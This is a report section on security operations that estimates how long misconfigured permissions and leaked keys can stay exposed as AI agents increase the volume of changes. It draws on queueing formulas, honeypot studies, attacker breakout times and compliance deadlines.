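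## How long may an unsafe change stay in place as agents make more of them?

How long an unsafe change may stay in place depends mainly on who could find the exposure. In experiments, strangers often found keys exposed on the public internet within minutes, too fast for most alerts to prevent. A folder open only to a company's own staff can probably stay that way for a day or two. As agents make more changes, these time limits have to get shorter, or more exposures will be open at any time.

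### More changes mean more open exposures

A company can estimate how many unsafe changes are in force at any time from how often it makes them and how long they last:

average number in force = unsafe changes per day × mean exposure window in days

This is Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961 for queues in general. Suppose a company makes 100 changes a day, 1% of them are unsafe, and each unsafe one stays in place for eight days. In a year it makes 365 unsafe changes, which add up to 2,920 days of exposure. Dividing by 365 days gives an average of eight unsafe changes in place at any time.

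If agents raise the number of changes tenfold and nothing else improves, 80 unsafe changes are open at any time. The company could get back to eight by cutting the mean window to 0.8 days (about 19 hours) or by reducing the unsafe share from 1% to 0.1%.

The law uses the mean window, and substituting the median can be badly misleading. In the earlier example of 100 permission mistakes a year, the median mistake lasted one day and the mean was 5.45 days. That company has about 1.5 mistakes open on average, but the median would give 0.27.

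More changes can also lengthen the window. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each alert and is busy 80% of the time, alerts wait 40 minutes on average, by the queue formula used earlier. If alerts rise by 20%, the analyst is busy 96% of the time and the mean wait is four hours. By Little's law, the number of alerts waiting grows from about three to 23. If alerts rise by 25%, the queue grows without limit.

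Agents can also repeat a mistake quickly. Suppose an agent wrongly assumes that a group contains only the reporting team, and gives the group access to another folder every minute. It exposes 60 folders an hour until someone stops it, so stopping the agent matters more than repairing any single folder. In a poll previewed by ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident, and 32% thought they could within an hour. The preview gives no sample size, and halting a whole AI system may be harder than disabling one agent's account.

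### The chance that someone finds an exposure

An open folder does little harm if nobody finds it before the company closes it. If the chance of discovery is the same at every moment, then:

probability that someone finds the exposure = 1 − e^(−hW)

Here h is the rate of discovery and W is the exposure window. If discovery takes a day on average, h is one per day:

| Exposure window | Chance that someone finds it |
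|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8% |
| 1 day | 63% |
| 8 days | Almost 100% |

At this rate, cutting an exposure from a year to eight days reduces how many people find it and how long they have to copy the data, but hardly changes whether anyone finds it.

The formula also shows that keeping the number of open exposures constant may not be enough. At first, the company makes one unsafe change a day, and outsiders find almost every one. After tenfold growth, with the window cut to 19 hours, eight exposures are still open at any time. But the company now makes ten unsafe changes a day, and outsiders have a 55% chance of finding each one, so they find five or six a day instead of about one.

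To get back to one a day, the company has to cut the chance of discovery to 10%, which means a window of about two and a half hours, 76 times shorter than the original eight days. The cut is this large because the original window was so long that it offered almost no protection. Once windows are much shorter than the usual time to discovery, a tenfold rise in unsafe changes requires a window about ten times shorter.

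### How quickly outsiders find exposures on the internet

The one-day average is only an assumption. Researchers can measure discovery with honeypots, which are decoy systems or files that they expose to see who accesses them.

Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes an experiment with 75 code repositories, each containing a working AWS key. Codatus made each repository public for one of five periods, from 60 seconds to 12 hours, with 15 repositories per period. The earliest activity came after six minutes, and most first visits came after about eight. No outsider reached any repository that was public for only 60 seconds.

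This pattern doesn't quite fit the formula, which assumes that visitors arrive at random. The cluster at about eight minutes suggests that scanners pick up new public repositories after a roughly fixed delay. If so, a company is safer than the formula implies if it closes the repository within five minutes, and less safe if it takes ten.

Discovery was also far from certain. The three outside operations that used the keys reached 32, eight and two repositories, or at most 42 of the 75. At least 18 of the 60 repositories with longer exposures had no recorded outside use of their keys, although some of those exposures may have ended before the scanners arrived. Codatus is developing a paid service that warns customers when repository settings change, so it benefits if exposures look urgent.

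Outsiders used the leaked keys 139 times, including 38 times after the key's repository was private again. GitHub's secret scanning reported the keys to AWS, but AWS's restrictions took effect only 4.5 to 9 hours after exposure. The exposure window for a leaked key should therefore run until the company cancels the key.

Other experiments also found that outsiders discover exposed keys quickly. Entro Security, which sells protection for cloud keys, found in *LLMjacking in the Wild* that outsiders first probed leaked keys after 17 minutes on average and nine minutes at the fastest. Security Magazine's *Vulnerable information is discovered within minutes by cybercriminals* (2023) reports a similar experiment by Orca Security, another vendor, which placed decoys in nine cloud environments. Attackers typically found the keys in as little as two minutes.

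CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) measured how soon exposed AWS keys were used. For five days in May 2026, the blog ran a decoy AI server containing such keys. In six cases, someone used a key between 30 and 105 seconds after a visitor first read it, and a seventh case took 37 minutes. These times do not include how long the server was online before anyone found it, but they show that a company has very little time to react once a key has been read. In Cox's measurements, CloudTrail entries took about two and a half minutes to arrive, by which time the six faster users had already tested their keys.

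How soon attackers discover an exposed key also depends on where it is. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks internet attacks, describes keys on GitHub that attackers tried within minutes, while keys elsewhere went untested for days. A crawler may have collected those untested keys much earlier, so a key's first use can come long after its discovery.

A few scanners account for much of this activity. Almost all the tests of the GitHub keys came from one company, and a single operation made 126 of the 139 uses that Codatus recorded. Discovery rates could therefore change a great deal if one operator started or stopped scanning.

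Many exposures are not keys, and outsiders seem to take longer to exploit some of them. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) describes a decoy that imitated a hospital system from November 2024 to August 2025. The decoy received 3,425 requests in DICOM, the format hospitals use for medical images. About 87% were simple connection tests and 12% were searches for records.

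That is about 12.5 requests a day over nine months, including about 1.5 searches. If requests arrived independently, a server open for two hours would have a 65% chance of receiving at least one request and a 12% chance of receiving a search. The real chances are probably lower, because one visitor may send several requests in a row.

Storage folders also attract many visitors who take nothing. APNIC's *Using honeybuckets to characterize cloud storage scanning in the wild* (2024) describes decoy folders that drew visits from 6,567 network addresses. Just over 700 of these, or about one in nine, tried to download a file. The most popular file was a list of clients, with 160 downloads. More than 100 addresses uploaded files, but only two of those files warned that the folder was public.

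The experiments give these times and rates:

| Source | What was exposed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Codatus | Keys in 75 code repositories | First visit usually after about 8 minutes |
| Entro Security | Cloud keys | First probe after 17 minutes on average |
| Security Magazine | Keys in nine cloud environments, 2023 | Discovery in as little as 2 minutes |
| CyberDesserts | Keys on a decoy AI server | First use 30 to 105 seconds after reading, in six of seven cases |
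| *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* | An imitation hospital system | About 12.5 requests a day, including 1.5 searches |

Attack counts are harder to convert into a time. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that decoys imitating exposed AI systems recorded 972 attacks a day, or one every 89 seconds on average. The rate for a single system would depend on how many decoys there were and how often the same attackers returned.

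Owners are much slower to remove exposed keys than strangers are to find them. The working keys that Demir and colleagues found on websites had been public for a year on average. If strangers find a typical key within minutes or hours, an owner who removes it after a month is far too late.

### Exposures inside a company

These rates don't apply to the payroll folder or the two-hour exposure at Meta, because internet scanners can't see data that only employees can reach. Discovery depends on staff who come across the data, look for it or search for something related.

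Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 2,000 employees, and each has a 1 in 60,000 chance of coming across the payroll folder on any given day. On average, someone would find it after 30 days. The chance that someone finds it is 0.3% if the folder is open for two hours and 23% if it is open for eight days.

Better search could raise that rate considerably. An AI assistant that searches every file an employee is allowed to read might show colleagues' salaries to someone who asks about pay bands, even if that person never opens the folder. If this made discovery ten times as fast, the chance that someone would discover an eight-day exposure would be 93%. A company could measure its own rate by placing a fake salary file where all staff can read it and recording when someone first opens it.

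An internal exposure can also help an outsider who has stolen an employee's login. Attackers misused valid accounts in 35% of the cloud incidents in CrowdStrike's *Global Threat Report* (2026). If every employee can read the payroll folder, an attacker can steal it with any one of 2,000 logins.

### How fast attackers move once they have access

CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time between an attacker's first access and their move to another system. For criminal groups it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, 65% faster than in 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes. The fastest breakout in 2025 took 27 seconds. *CrowdStrike flags faster AI-driven cyber attacks worldwide* (Salivio, 2026) mentions another intrusion in which attackers began copying data out within four minutes. CrowdStrike is a security vendor, so it has an interest in making speed look important.

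These times start when an attacker gets in, which may be long after a company makes the mistake. If an attacker takes about eight minutes to find a leaked key, a minute or so to test it and 29 minutes to break out, a wider intrusion begins roughly 40 minutes after exposure, though this is only a rough guide because the figures come from different attacks. The invented fast organisation, with a detection latency of 32 minutes, would have about eight minutes left to cancel the key.

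*M-Trends 2026*, from Mandiant, gives a much shorter figure of 22 seconds for the median time between a first criminal group's earliest activity and a second group also having access. In 2022, the median was more than eight hours. Some summaries misdescribe the 22-second figure, including ISACA's, which calls it "the entire window a defender has" before the attack is over.

The first group often installs the second group's malware automatically, and the second group may not use it until later, so the fall does not mean that attackers now finish in seconds. Only 9% of the incidents Mandiant investigated in 2025 involved this division of labour.

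The times can be very different. In one case, the first group handed off access about 70 minutes after its malware was created on a computer, and the second group began hands-on activity about 45 minutes later. The whole period was nearly two hours, not the 70 minutes given in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In another intrusion, defenders already on alert after an earlier attack removed the second group within two hours of its arrival, before it could do serious damage.

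The 22-second figure is therefore a poor target for how quickly to repair configuration mistakes. It is still a good reason to take minor malware alerts seriously, since a second group may already have access when the alert arrives.

Attackers may soon move faster than these 2025 figures suggest, because more of them are using AI. CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by attackers who used AI in 2025 than in 2024. But Mandiant attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to human and systemic failures.

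### How fast the number of changes is growing

The best evidence on growth comes from program code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total volume rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Because volume also grew, the number that got none rose roughly ninefold.

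Automated review filled much of the gap, rising from about 19% to 84% of pull requests. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed near 50%.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But the number of these reversals per developer grew by about 40%. Developers reverse only the mistakes they notice, so neither figure includes mistakes that went undetected.

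AI may not have caused all of the growth. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase per developer to AI use. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so its results are closer to an upper limit than to an industry average.

Data from other organisations also show less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. By mid-2026, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use. A second person formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, and the rate for those with traces was typically eight percentage points lower. Reviewers wrote far fewer comments per line on both kinds than in early 2024.

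Automated review may not ease the load on the remaining human reviewers. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume. But developers with the heaviest load may be the most likely to adopt it, which could hide a benefit.

These studies count changes to code, and changes to live settings may grow at a different rate. Anthropic classified 17% of Claude Code sessions as mainly for operating software. Those sessions are closer to the subject, but each may contain many configuration changes or none. A company can get a better figure by counting the configuration changes in its own audit log each month. If configuration changes grew 3.1-fold, like the pull requests, the company in the first example would have 25 unsafe changes open at any time instead of eight.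 To stay at eight, it would have to cut the mean window from eight days to about two and a half.

### What existing rules require

Several security standards set time limits, but most of these cover the time between checks or the time allowed for repairs, not how long a mistake may go unnoticed.

Version 4.0.1 (2024) of PCI DSS, the standard for organisations that handle payment cards, requires them to review important security logs at least once a day, compare critical files at least once a week and review people's access rights at least every six months.

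NIST's catalogue of security controls, *SP 800-53 Revision 5*, mostly lets each organisation set its own numbers, such as how often it must review logs and access rights. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for US government use, sets many of these numbers itself. Its Revision 5 rules require providers to review logs at least once a week and to repair serious weaknesses within 30 days of discovery, moderate ones within 90 and minor ones within 180.

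In December 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued Directive 25-01, which requires federal agencies to apply a set of secure cloud settings and report the results of automated checks, either continuously or every three months. CISA's Directive 23-02, from 2023, gives agencies 14 days to protect a device's management page or take it off the public internet, starting when they discover the exposure or CISA reports it.

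| Rule | Time | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | 1 day, 1 week or 6 months | Gap between checks |
| NIST SP 800-53 | The organisation decides | Gap between checks |
| FedRAMP Revision 5, log review | 1 week | Gap between checks |
| FedRAMP Revision 5, unauthorised components | 5 minutes | Detection time |
| FedRAMP Revision 5, known weaknesses | 30, 90 or 180 days | Repair time |
| CISA Directive 25-01 | Continuous or 3 months | Gap between reports |
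| CISA Directive 23-02 | 14 days | Repair time |

FedRAMP's five-minute limit is the only true detection time in the table. It covers components that should not be there, such as an unknown server, so it would not apply to a wrong permission on a folder the company knows about. FedRAMP has also begun introducing a new approval process called 20x, which has different rules.

A company could follow the PCI DSS schedule and still leave the payroll folder open for months. Its daily log review would catch Alice's change only if it covered the folder's logs and the reviewer recognised the mistake. Otherwise, the next chance to catch it would be the six-monthly access review, on average three months after the change.

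### Limits for three kinds of change

A company can calculate its own limits by deciding how many discoveries a year it is willing to accept. If it makes N unsafe changes of one kind in a year and accepts B discoveries, each change may have a B/N chance of discovery. Solving the discovery formula for the window gives:

longest acceptable window = −ln(1 − B/N) / h

When B is much smaller than N, this is close to B / (N × h), so doubling the number of unsafe changes or the rate of discovery halves the window.

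The example below uses the company that makes 365 unsafe changes a year. The split between the three kinds, the acceptable number of discoveries, and all but the first of the discovery times are assumptions. The first discovery time comes from the searches for records on the decoy hospital system. For a lost protection, "discovery" means an attack or accident that the protection would have stopped.

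| Kind of unsafe change | Per year | Mean time to discovery | Discoveries accepted per year | Longest window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private data open to the internet | 15 | 15.5 hours | 1 | 64 minutes |
| Sensitive folder open to all staff | 100 | 30 days | 5 | 37 hours |
| Lost protection, such as a log switched off | 250 | 1 year | 5 | 7.4 days |

These windows include repair time. The fast organisation, with a detection latency of 32 minutes, would have about half an hour left to close a folder exposed to the internet. The slow organisation, which takes 65 hours to detect a change, would miss the limit for an internal folder before it began the repair. Repair alone, at the 7 to 35 days Andrew measured, would use up nearly all of the longest window or exceed it.

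With more changes, the limits fall quickly:

| Kind of unsafe change | Current volume | 3.1 times as many | 10 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data open to the internet | 64 minutes | 20 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Sensitive folder open to all staff | 37 hours | 12 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Lost protection | 7.4 days | 2.4 days | 18 hours |

At ten times the volume, the fast organisation could still meet the limit for internal folders but not the six-minute limit for public ones. It would have to block those changes before they take effect, or have software reverse them immediately. A daily scan would also be too slow for the 18-hour limit on lost protections.

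The company needs to prevent key leaks even at the current volume. If discovery takes 17 minutes on average, as in Entro Security's experiment, the 64-minute limit falls to 70 seconds, so an alert based on CloudTrail would usually arrive too late. The company could scan code for keys before publishing it, or give programs temporary credentials so that there is no long-lasting key to leak.

The limit for internal folders is the least certain because nobody has measured the 30-day discovery time. If an AI search assistant cut that time to three days, the limit at current volume would fall from 37 hours to under four hours. If agents' changes became half as likely to be unsafe, all the limits would roughly double.

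A single target for all changes, such as a mean window of 24 hours, is easier to explain and track than several, but staff could meet it by closing easy, harmless cases and leaving a serious one open. If 99 trivial mistakes last an hour each and one public folder of medical records stays open for 60 days, the mean is about 15 hours, which is within the target.

Separate limits for each kind of change avoid most of this problem, especially if the company also reports how many cases are over their limit and how long the oldest has been open. One number is not enough even when nobody cheats, as the company that He and colleagues studied shows. Developers there reached their target without splitting work into smaller pieces, and their pull requests got larger. But the target counted only merged pull requests, so it did not reflect the fall in human review.

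Separate limits require someone to judge how serious each case is, which can take longer than the limit allows. Classifying folders in advance is quicker. If the payroll folder already has a "sensitive" label when Alice or her agent opens it to all staff, the alert can go to the front of the queue. Unclassified folders could get the sensitive limit by default, which would give their owners a reason to label the harmless ones.
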